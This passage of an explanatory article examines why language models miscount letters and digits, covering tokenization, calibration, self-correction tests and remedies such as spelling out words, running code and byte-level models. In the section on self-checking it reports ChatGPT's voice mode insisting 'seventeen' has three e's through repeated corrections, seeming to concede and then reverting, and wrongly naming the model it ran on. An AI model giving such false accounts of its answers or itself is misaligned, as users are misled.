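| After training on preferences between answers | 621 | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 852 | 1.94 |

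The entropy does not depend on the length of the answer, and it fell at every stage as the models concentrated probability on fewer ways to begin the answer. Together with the one-token results from *Mind the Gap*, this drop makes it unlikely that length normalization created the effect, although it may have exaggerated it.

None of this shows that tokenization causes the confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* connects the way models continue from a wrong first token to the splitting of rare names, but it does not test whether the link is causal. It neither changes how any name is split nor compares equally familiar names with different numbers of tokens. Each base model also uses the same vocabulary as its post-trained version, so a difference in tokenizers cannot explain why one is so much more overconfident than the other.

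### Semantic entropy

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Comparing the exact words would overstate the model's uncertainty, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares, using the formula Wu and colleagues applied to token probabilities. If four of ten answers place a waterfall in Slovenia, three in Serbia and three in Bulgaria, the semantic entropy is 1.09. If all ten say Slovenia, it is 0, even though that answer is wrong.

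Researchers usually judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In *The Alignment Paradox*, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones.

The post-trained models often repeated their mistakes. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68.4% of the errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. The correct answer appeared in only about 7% of cases for Mistral-7B and 6% for Qwen3-8B. Much of this repetition is expected, because the study selected errors to which the models had given a high probability, and a model produces high-probability answers often.

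The selection may also account for part of the drop to 0.51. In a separate test limited to answers above the 0.95 threshold, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. At that level, the samples are nearly unanimous whether the answer is right or wrong, so agreement barely distinguishes the two. The entropy of the next-token probabilities did better on the same answers, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. Evaluators with access to probabilities should therefore keep them even when the model seems certain.

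Semantic entropy also depends on grouping answers correctly. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the tools usually used to compare answers. One kind gave an average similarity of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris. Another gave 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other had the key fact changed. With a comparison tool trained for this purpose, the best method reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

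Grading errors affect the AUROC too. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a random fraction e of the correctness labels is wrong, the measured value becomes AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true value of 0.78 is measured as 0.72. Letter counts and sums largely avoid both problems, because a program can group and grade the answers exactly. Names are harder to group and grade because they can have several accepted forms.

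### When models are calibrated over meanings

Sampling also provides a confidence score that does not depend on how the tokenizer splits an answer. If 35 of 50 sampled answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. This share counts all wordings and segmentations of the same answer together, so it needs neither length normalization nor a separate sum over segmentations.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (ICLR 2026), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores match accuracy. They ran more than 650 evaluations with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group was right.

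Base models were almost always well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Small models were less accurate than large ones but as well calibrated. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated and typically overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on the math problems. It made base models underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right but made up too small a share of the samples.

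Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to their training. Suppose that, on certain questions, a model's most common answer makes up 70% of its samples but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every way of writing that answer would improve the model's predictions of its training text. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would improve its predictions. Training should make these adjustments if they are easy to learn, which requires the model to predict roughly how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token.

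That condition is plausible for a capital city but not for a long calculation, where the model cannot predict the result in advance. To test it, the researchers trained small additions to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The model was better calibrated when these predictions were more accurate. The proof covers only part of the explanation, and the rest depends on experiments like this one.

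The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, because that training no longer aims to predict text. In a comparison of three related versions of Mistral-7B, the one trained on preferences was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the one trained only on example answers were better calibrated. *The Alignment Paradox* agrees about base models and preference training, but reports that training on example answers quadrupled confident errors in the Llama series. The two papers used different models and measures, so their results may not conflict.

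If this explanation is right, tokenization can make a model wrong without making it overconfident. A base model that cannot tell whether a word has one, two or three r's could divide its answers among the three numbers in proportion to how often each is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test spelling or letter counts, so whether models do this is unknown. Their theory also applies only to questions similar to the training text, which may contain few letter counts.

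The same method works for products that show only text, as long as the evaluator can ask the question repeatedly in fresh conversations. Its main drawbacks are that repeated queries can be expensive and the estimate is imprecise. With 50 samples, a share of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A low temperature setting also increases agreement among the answers, because it makes the model favor its most probable tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. An evaluator who cannot control the temperature should report the result as agreement among answers, not as the model's probability.

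## Checking whether the model can notice the problem itself

On September 13, 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode says that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four. ChatGPT spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and still counted three. Landymore reports that it kept to three through repeated corrections. It then seemed to give in, but when Husk asked whether it agreed, it said the answer was still three.

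ChatGPT also told Husk that it was running GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. Husk asked why the user's objections had not triggered a handover, and the employee called this a "good point".

Text tokens may have had nothing to do with the miscount. GPT-Live-1's engineers explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) that the model takes in and produces a continuous stream of audio. The letters were also already separate in its own speech. But the conversation still shows that several safeguards can fail at once. A model could catch a tokenization error if it could identify how its text is split, flag in advance a question that depends on letters or digits, or detect a wrong answer after giving it. A model may have one of these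 abilities without the others, so each needs its own test.

### Knowing how the text is split

Each token takes up one position in the model's input, so the input contains information about how many tokens a word was split into. But the model may not be able to report it. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could not reliably tell an oddly segmented word from a misspelled one.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested the related question of whether a model's answers about language reflect its own probabilities. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences. For the prompted measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared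 the probabilities of its possible answers.

Agreement between the two measures would not prove introspection. Models trained on similar text have similar preferences, so a model's answers could match its own probabilities only because they match those of any similar model. Song and colleagues therefore included near-copies, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting values. If model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, then

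correlation(A's answers, A's probabilities) > correlation(A's answers, B's probabilities)

even when B is a near-copy of A. They found no such advantage. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of a near-copy about as well as its own, and in the grammar test, no correlation exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result.

This is a null result from open models, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. An earlier study found that models trained to predict their own outputs, including details such as their second character, predicted those outputs better than other models did. Song and colleagues point out that this study did not control for how similar the models were.

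The experiment measured access to probabilities, not to segmentation, and no published study appears to test access to segmentation directly. An evaluator can test it in an open model by supplying the same word split into two tokens and then into four, and asking each time how many tokens the word has. The text is identical and both splits are unusual, so the answers of a model without access to the segmentation should not differ systematically. For example, if the model gives the same number for both versions of 85 words out of 200, and the four-token version gets the higher number for 60 of the other 115 and the lower number for 55, the result is no evidence of access, but a split of 100 to 15 would be strong evidence.

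With closed models, the evaluator can only ask several models about the same new strings and check whether each model's answers fit its own tokenizer better than they fit the other models' tokenizers. Famous words don't work for this test because their segmentations appear in training text.

If the tokenizer is public, people can check how it splits a word without asking the model. More importantly, a model's explanation that it miscounted because "strawberry" is split into "straw" and "berry" may be repeating what people have written about language models. Models can lack even basic information about themselves. ChatGPT, for example, could not name the model it was running on.

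### Whether phantom edits show a false belief

In a phantom edit, a model returns the original word in different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues write that the models "believe" they have made the edit. The researchers base this on comparing token numbers and did not ask the models whether the word had changed.

A simpler explanation is that the models copied the word and the brackets changed its spacing. A model that drops the brackets writes the token that includes a space, while a model that keeps them writes the token without the space, which differs from the token in the original article. The paper does not specify which tokens served as the reference or how changes caused by brackets were counted. But it describes the two words as identical after whitespace normalization, so a case could still count as a phantom edit if the spacing differed.

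Such cases are probably the majority. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced one token with one other token. Two tokens with the same letters can hardly differ except in spacing, and the researchers name such pairs as a main cause. A missing space can also turn one token into several, which would explain their example "unbelievable".

Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. The share of phantom edits fell to 5% or less, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. The researchers conclude that the models could find replacements all along. That may be true, but it does not show a false belief, because blocking a word's tokens would also force a model that was merely copying the word to write something else.

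Four versions of the task would help to separate the explanations:

| Version | The model mistakes new tokens for a new word | The model copies, and spacing changes the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the words in brackets | phantom edits | phantom edits |
| Copy the article but leave out the brackets | few changed tokens | as many changed tokens as before |
| Replace words marked by an asterisk after them | phantom edits | few phantom edits |
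| Ask afterwards whether the word changed | "yes" | "no" |

The asterisk leaves the space before the word in place. The last question is the weakest test, because a model may claim success without checking. Phantom edits are good evidence that models write the same word in different tokens, but until someone runs these controls, we can't infer much from them about what the models believe they did.

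### Recognizing a token-sensitive question

A model can learn from its training text that language models often get questions about letters wrong, much as a person can know they are bad at remembering faces. It can then treat these questions with caution, even without access to its own tokens.

In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to describe the patterns in 189 questions it had failed, and gave it the correct answers. It produced 14 patterns, of which eight remained after two rounds of human feedback, including text manipulation and complex counting. GPT-4 then wrote new questions for these patterns and correctly answered only 44.96% of the 1,835 that the researchers kept. So it could describe its weak points well enough to write questions that exposed them. However, it had the correct answers and human help, and describing a weakness in general is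 easier than recognizing it in a question before answering.

A model's use of tools gives more direct evidence. When a model hands a question to a calculator, a program or a stronger model, it in effect classifies the question as one it should not answer alone. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) examined when OpenAI's models chose to use code. GPT-4o, which was free to run code or not, multiplied small numbers correctly without it and used it for very large ones. It made its errors on medium-sized numbers, which were already too long for it but which it still multiplied without code.

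GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 used code as soon as the multiplications became slightly complex, and both got every one right. Using code early made them more reliable than the stronger model, but it does not show that they were better at recognizing their own limits, since a model that always used code would also get every answer right.

A model can also run code without really checking its answer. In a puzzle that asks for an equation equal to 24, GPT-4o mini sometimes wrote code that only evaluated a guess it had already made, whereas a correct program from GPT-3.5 searched through the possibilities. For a letter-counting question, the evaluator should check whether the code counts the letters in the string or just prints a number.

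The "seventeen" conversation shows the same weakness in a newer product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that the voice model delegates questions that need web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. Counting the e's in a word doesn't appear to need any of these. Uberti and Malkani describe how the system prepares the stronger model at the start of a conversation so that a handover causes little delay, but they don't describe what triggers a handover. If the trigger is how hard a question looks, the voice model will often fail to hand over letter questions.

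To measure whether a model can notice which questions it is likely to get wrong, an evaluator first runs each question several times without tools to find the ones it fails. The evaluator then runs the same questions with a tool available. Suppose the model fails 120 of 400 questions without the tool. If it then uses the tool on 30 of those 120 and 70 of the other 280, the tool may fix 30 errors, but the model has used it on 25% of both groups, so it has not recognized the difficult questions. If it uses the tool on 90 of the 120 and 70 of the 280, the rates are 75% and 25%, so it is choosing the tool more often for questions it would otherwise get wrong.

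The set should also include each letter question with the letters already separated. A model that delegates both versions equally often is responding to the topic rather than recognizing which strings the tokenizer obscures, though this is still a sensible policy.

### Stated confidence on questions that look easy

Most models do not have a stronger model to call, but any chat model can be prompted to rate its confidence in an answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports these ratings for 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

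This average does not show how strongly the results depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

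The researchers also built a test with precisely adjustable difficulty. A model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age will die, and states its confidence that the guess is within a certain number of years. Life tables give the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% confidence, and the true probability was 92.0%. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models.

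None of the six sets includes questions about letters. Whether such questions count as easy or hard depends on how often the model gets them right, not on how simple they seem to a person. In CharBench, the seven models averaged 77.3% accuracy at counting a character's occurrences and 32.4% at finding its last position. A model with those accuracies that stated 90% confidence on both tasks would be overconfident by about 13 percentage points on the first and 58 on the second. A current reasoning model that writes out the letters may get nearly all of these questions right, in which case they would be easy for it and a stated 90% could be too low.

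Letter questions could produce even more overconfidence than other hard questions. In the life-expectancy test, the prompt shows the difficulty, because "within one year" is plainly harder than "within 20 years", but a question about the last r in a word doesn't show how the tokenizer has split the word. This prediction is based on the hard-easy effect and still needs testing.

Not all newer models are overconfident. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling specific words from books. Most models did well on the mathematics questions, one of which depends on the third decimal digit of a square root. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 82.7%.

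The way an evaluator asks for confidence also affects how overconfident a model appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly 100% confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. An evaluator who asks such a model only for a percentage may learn little about letter questions in particular.

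A model's stated confidence can add information beyond its token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for statistically corrected token probabilities. Stated confidence still helped predict when a model would abstain, even when the analysis controlled for those probabilities.

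### An experiment on confidence and segmentation

No published study appears to break down models' stated confidence on letter or digit questions by how the tokenizer splits the text. Such a study would show whether a model becomes less sure when the tokenizer makes a question harder.

The test should use questions about the position of a letter in a word, because token length was the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors on that task. In one group of words, the letter lies in a token of at least six letters, and in the other, it lies in a token of at most three. The two groups should have the same word lengths and the same correct answers, with similar word frequencies. Each word appears twice, in separate conversations, once plain and once with its letters separated. A further comparison uses factual questions that the model answers about as accurately as the questions about plain words with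 long tokens.

The main measure is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For a single question, confidence minus correctness (1 or 0) has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when accuracy is near 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

n = 2 × 0.5² × 2.8² / 0.10² = 392

words in each group, or about 400. A 5-point difference would take almost 1,600. The results might look like this:

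| Group (400 questions each) | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long token, plain word | 55% | 92% | 37 points |
| Short token, plain word | 70% | 92% | 22 points |
| Long token, letters separated | 85% | 93% | 8 points |
| Short token, letters separated | 85% | 93% | 8 points |
| Factual questions | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

In this invented example, the model is 15 points less accurate on words with long tokens than on words with short tokens, but just as confident. This accuracy gap disappears when the letters are separated, so the words with long tokens are not harder for some other reason. The model is less confident on factual questions that it gets wrong just as often, which suggests that it is especially overconfident about letters. If its confidence on unseparated words were 15 points lower for long tokens than for short ones, it would be registering the difficulty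 in some form.

For digits, the groups can be additions written without commas, with commas placed from the right, and with commas placed from the left. In every version, the evaluator should measure confidence in words, as a percentage, and by offering an option to abstain, each in a separate run. Asking about confidence before the model answers half the time, and afterward the other half, would distinguish recognizing a difficult question from doubting a finished answer.

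### Noticing a wrong answer afterwards

A model that misses the difficulty beforehand may still catch the mistake once it has written the answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the ability to recognize an error from the tendency to correct one's own. The test places the same wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and lets the model continue. The result is the blind spot:

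blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error / accuracy after user's error)

A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its success rate falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct their errors but did not start to do so without the added word.

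Tsui attributes this to training data. The examples used to train ordinary assistants seldom contain words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while a typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens.

These figures come mostly from errors that Tsui inserted, many of them in questions the models could easily answer. When the models' own mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That range is probably a better guide to how often a model would notice its own mistakes on letter questions, although the benchmark covers mathematics, logic and facts, and does not appear to include spelling. The correct answer may be recoverable in some cases, since small models can encode a correct letter count that they do not report.

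Another way to check a model against itself is to have it produce something and examine it later. In *Can I understand what I create?* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2024), models wrote paragraphs with a specified number of words between 50 and 149, then counted the words in a separate conversation. GPT-4's count matched the specified number in 3% of cases, and the other six models' counts matched in 0% or 1%. A mismatch doesn't show whether the writing or the counting failed. For letters, the evaluator can ask for a word with exactly three e's, have the model count the e's in a new conversation, and check both steps with a program. The new conversation is essential because otherwise the model can repeat the number from the request.

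A test of noticing also needs correct answers, because otherwise a model that objects to everything will seem good at spotting errors. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 wrong and 100 right answers from one model to questions about the letters in words, then presents each in a new conversation as a user's claim. If the model rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, it can often tell them apart, but if it rejects 60 of each, it cannot. The evaluator then puts the same answers in the model's own turn and asks it to check them. If the number of wrong answers it rejects falls from 60 to 20 while the number of right ones stays the same, the model is missing many errors in its own turn that it catches in a user's.

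Objections from a user need the same control. If ChatGPT had changed its answer to four when Husk corrected it, that alone would not have shown that it noticed the fourth e, because some models give in to any objection. The evaluator should also object to correct answers and propose a wrong number. Asking the question again without objecting is less informative because post-trained models often give the same wrong answer, which semantic entropy then misses.

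If the model spells the word before it counts, a program can compare the letters with the stated number. In the "seventeen" conversation, this check would have exposed the contradiction without a tokenizer, a confidence score or a second model.

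## Reducing the errors

Spelling a word out gives a program something to check and makes a correct answer more likely. This remedy takes the least effort because it changes only the prompt. Reasoning modes take more computation and running code takes some engineering, but neither requires training. Developers who can train the model can also use spelling exercises, a different tokenizer for numbers, or conversion to bytes. Conversion to bytes takes the most resources and slows down everything the model writes.

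### Spelling the word first

When a model writes "b o o k k e e p e r", each letter becomes a separate token. The model reads these tokens as it writes the next ones, so it no longer has to remember which letters a longer token contains. Without the spaces, the model would probably write the word in its usual tokens.

A model can know how a word is spelled and still fail to use the spelling. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on the CUTE benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation. Without reasoning, the model spelled all 400 words correctly in one task, but in another it swapped two letters correctly in only 11% of cases.

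The prompt should therefore ask for the letters and a running count together. For the e's in "bookkeeper", the model would write:

b 0, o 0, o 0, k 0, k 0, e 1, e 2, p 2, e 3, r 3

When a model lists a word's letters separately and keeps a running count, each number depends only on the previous number and the current letter, so the model never has to count across the whole word at once. In the 2024 experiments by Zhang, Cao and You, separate letters and a running count worked far better together than either did alone. To answer a question about position, the model can number the letters instead. To edit a word, it can change the numbered list and then join the letters.

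Three errors can still occur when a model spells out a word, and a program can detect each of them. The model may misspell the word or "correct" an unusual spelling, such as "strawberrry", so that the joined letters differ from the original string. It may miscount the letters, which the program can check by recounting them. After an edit, it may join the letters wrongly or write a familiar word instead, so that the final word doesn't match the listed letters. An application that shows users only the final answer should still keep the spelled-out letters for these checks.

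### Reasoning modes

Reasoning models often separate the letters without being told to. Zhang, Tong and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3.8-27B's thinking mode raised its average score on CUTE from 75.2% to 89.4%. The table shows eight of the 14 tasks.

| Task | Without thinking | With thinking | Cut off at the length limit, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 100% | 99% | 1% |
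| Say whether a word contains a letter | 83.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Delete a letter | 67.5% | 94% | 1% |
| Replace a letter | 37.2% | 88% | 0% |
| Insert a letter | 21.2% | 85% | 2% |
| Swap two letters | 11.0% | 94% | 1% |
| Swap two words | 76.8% | 77% | 23% |
| Delete a word | 96.8% | 64% | 36% |

Thinking fixed most of the letter errors, but it hurt performance on deleting a word from a sentence, a task that needs no knowledge of letters. On that task, the model wrote 3,306 tokens on average, and 36 of 100 answers reached the 4,096-token limit. The other 64 were apparently all correct, so a higher limit might have recovered some of the 36. The thinking runs used fewer questions and a higher temperature, so small differences in the table mean little.

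*SyntaxBench* gives similarly mixed results for other open models. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes with 95.2% accuracy when thinking was off and 88.6% when it was on. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well in both modes on the easier tasks.

Another task was to count the characters in a word. Without thinking, models were correct on 97.7% of English words of one token and 46.2% of words of six or more. With thinking, accuracy fell only from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens also have more letters, so tokenization may not fully explain either decline. Some of the models ran in only one mode, which makes the comparison between modes less exact.

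Spelling out a text character by character is unreliable when the text is long. *SyntaxBench* asked models to extract the characters between two given positions in a document. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters. The best score was 6.75%, by a model with thinking enabled. To spell out such a document, a model would have to number thousands of characters, and one mistake would shift every later position.

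Failure usually shows up as a very long response, a missing answer, or a wrong answer after reasoning that looks careful. A sensible policy is to turn thinking on for questions about letters, leave it off for simple edits to whole words, and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

### Running code

Code can read the letters that tokenization hides from the model and count them correctly. In Python, `"bookkeeper".count("e")` returns 3, and extracting a passage by character position also takes one line. A program handles a long document as easily as a single word. Using code also removes most errors in long sums.

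A tool helps only if the model calls it, and models often answer questions about the letters in a word without doing so because the questions look easy. An application can instead apply a fixed rule, such as sending every request for a character count or a sum of long numbers to a program.

When a model writes a program to count letters, it may copy the user's text incorrectly. If it writes "strawberry" where the user wrote "strawberrry", the program will correctly count the letters in the wrong string. The safest design passes the user's original text directly to the program, so that the model writes only the code that processes it. The application, rather than the model, should also insert the result into the reply, since models sometimes miscopy a tool's output.

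Even with the right string, a program may compute something slightly different from what the user asked for. The command above treats "e" and "E" as different letters. Computers can store the last letter of "José" either as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, so Python may report a length of 4 or 5. Converting all text to one form first prevents this inconsistency. Amounts of money need decimal arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2.

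A simpler tool only returns a word with its letters separated. This prevents misspellings but leaves the rest of the task, such as counting, to the model. Unlike retokenizing the text at run time, it does not present the whole prompt in an unfamiliar segmentation.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that needs no training, which is to sample single bytes from an existing subword model. This addresses distortions that arise when a prompt ends in the middle of a token, like those caused by a space before an answer letter. But the model still computes with subword tokens, so the method gives it no new information about the letters inside them.

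### Practice on spelling

A developer who can train the model further can include exercises with letters. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of their effect in *Bolmo*, a paper mainly about byte-level models. For comparison, they continued training Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, on text that was about 0.04% spelling exercises. The exercises had the model spell and reverse words and swap, delete or replace letters, using 150,000 English words that did not appear in the CUTE test.

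The model's CUTE score rose from 56.9% to 72.9% with the same tokenizer. On EXECUTE, a similar benchmark in several languages, its score rose from 55.1% to 69.2%, even though all the training exercises were in English. Much of this model's trouble with letters therefore came from too little training on letter-level tasks.

The extra training also lowered the model's scores on two math benchmarks by 5.5 points each. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that the narrower choice of text and the training settings caused the drop. The exercises were probably too small a share of the text to cause a drop this large. Liao and Shi saw smaller losses when they trained a model on pronunciation. The model improved on three tasks about the sounds of words but lost 1.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 0.9% on MMLU.

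Letter-level exercises don't give a model direct access to the letters in its tokens, so it still relies on memory and may fail on rare tokens or on tasks it never practiced. Developers can check for this by leaving some words and one whole type of task out of the exercises, then testing the model on them. They also need to retest calibration, especially after preference training, which can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

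### Varied segmentations and spelling in the vectors

A developer can also vary the tokenizer's output during training. One method, BPE dropout, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, the tokenizer would usually split "straw" into st-raw, but sometimes into s-t-raw or st-r-aw. This rewards the model for learning that all three spell the same word.

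There is little evidence that training on varied segmentations reduces these errors. In the 2022 experiment with simple word vectors, a little variation helped only slightly and a lot did harm. Liao and Shi found that existing models can benefit from finer pieces without special training. When slashes separated the letters, probes of Llama 3.1 8B recognized rhymes with 85.1% accuracy a fifth of the way through the model's layers, compared with 79.8% for ordinary words. This shows that the model can use separate letters when it receives them, but not that varied training would improve its answers about words in their standard segmentation.

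Splitting words more finely also makes training sequences longer. To check whether the method worked, a developer can test the model on the same words in standard and alternative segmentations. If the model answers correctly only when the letters are separate, it has learned to handle the unusual tokens without learning which letters the usual ones contain.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* avoids the longer sequences by adding the spelling to each token's vector. The method looks up a vector for each of the token's first 16 bytes, marks it with the byte's position, and combines the results with the token's ordinary vector. Models of up to about 800 million parameters trained this way needed about 8% less computation to reach the same quality of text prediction as models with ordinary vectors.

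Adding the spelling to the input improved results, but the largest model still counted letters correctly only 27.4% of the time and found the letter at a given position only 16.2% of the time. The experiment used small models trained from scratch, without post-training, so it does not show how well the method would work in a large assistant or when added to a finished model.

### Tokenizers for numbers

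Errors with numbers often occur because a token doesn't show its place value. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, from April 2026, proposes a tokenizer that groups whole numbers in threes from the right and labels each group with k for thousands, m for millions and so on. The tokenizer groups digits after the decimal point from the left, labels these groups p, pp and so on, and fills incomplete ones with zeros.

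| Number | Proposed tokens |
|---|---|
| 8302080 | 8m, 302k, 080 |
| 9.9 | 9, decimal point, 900p |
| 9.11 | 9, decimal point, 110p |
| 0.1 | 0, decimal point, 100p |
| 0.10 | 0, decimal point, 100p |

Labeling each three-digit group with its place value gives it a fixed meaning, so the token 302k always means 302,000. Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 becomes a comparison of 110 thousandths with 900 thousandths. A developer can add either ten labels as separate tokens or 10,000 combined tokens such as 302k. Combined tokens keep sequences shorter, but the model must learn more new vectors.

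Nobody has yet shown that this scheme works, and the paper leaves experiments to future work. In principle, the scheme would prevent the misaligned groups that caused errors in the comma experiment. It would not obviously help with carries, because the model would still write its answer from left to right. It might not fully solve the decimal problem either, since Qwen2.5-7B made the same kind of mistake with single-digit tokens.

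In the last two rows of the table, 0.1 and 0.10 produce the same tokens, so the original number of decimal places is lost. This is a risk for financial data because a price could come back in a different format with no sign that anything had changed. The paper suggests adding a token that records the number of decimal places. A developer can test for the problem by running real figures through the tokenizer and back, then checking that the text is identical.

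The paper also reviews older proposals, including xVal and NumeroLogic. xVal represents a number as a single continuous value and loses the exact digits, so it is unsuitable for accounting. NumeroLogic writes the number of digits before each number. It improved addition of numbers with up to three digits, but its effect on longer numbers is an open question. Until a developer tests the triadic scheme, adding commas to the prompt is the better-supported way to group digits from the right.

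### Bolmo

A byte-level model always receives "bookkeeper" as ten separate tokens. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, explains that developers have rarely built such models because training one from scratch is expensive and can't easily keep up with improvements in subword models. Developers can instead convert an existing subword model.

The Bolmo models keep the large stack of layers from an Olmo model and put new, smaller parts around it. The first new part reads the bytes, and the second divides them into groups that resemble the old tokens. The second part looks one byte ahead, so it can end a group after "flower" in "flowerbed" without doing the same in "flowers". The old layers process one vector per group, and the last new part turns the result back into bytes.

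Training has two stages. In the first, which uses 9.8 billion tokens of text, the old layers stay fixed while the new parts learn to imitate the original model, including its token boundaries and probabilities. In the second, all parts train together on another 39.3 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the usual training for such a model. According to LMU Munich's announcement, the work appeared in *Nature* in October 2026.

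Bolmo 1B scored 60.0% on CUTE, compared with 27.5% for the model it came from. For the 7B version, the researchers also reported results for a comparison model that was given the same spelling practice but kept its tokenizer.

| Model | CUTE | EXECUTE | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 56.9% | 55.1% | 73.1% | 37.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after further training | 72.9% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 32.0% |
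| Bolmo 7B | 78.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% | 29.8% |

Bolmo gained 21.7 points on CUTE, but the subword model gained 16.0 points from further training alone, so the conversion to bytes added only 5.7. On EXECUTE, the conversion added 2.4 points. Most of the loss in math also occurred without the conversion.

Two other observations suggest that reading bytes is not enough. Minixhofer and colleagues noticed that without the exercises, their converted models did not learn these letter skills during the short training. Three earlier byte-level models of similar size, all trained from scratch, scored between 50.8% and 54.2% on CUTE, below the original Olmo 3. They had probably trained on less text, which may explain their lower scores, but they still handled letters badly with every letter in their input.

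Bolmo loses little speed because its large layers still process groups of bytes. It generated about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3.

### A 27-billion-parameter model that reads single bytes

Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B with a simpler design in November 2026. The model's vocabulary already contained the 256 single bytes, because its byte-pair encoding had started from them. They deleted all the merged tokens and kept the bytes and some special entries, which reduced the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. They left the other layers unchanged and did not group the bytes, so the whole model runs once for every byte.

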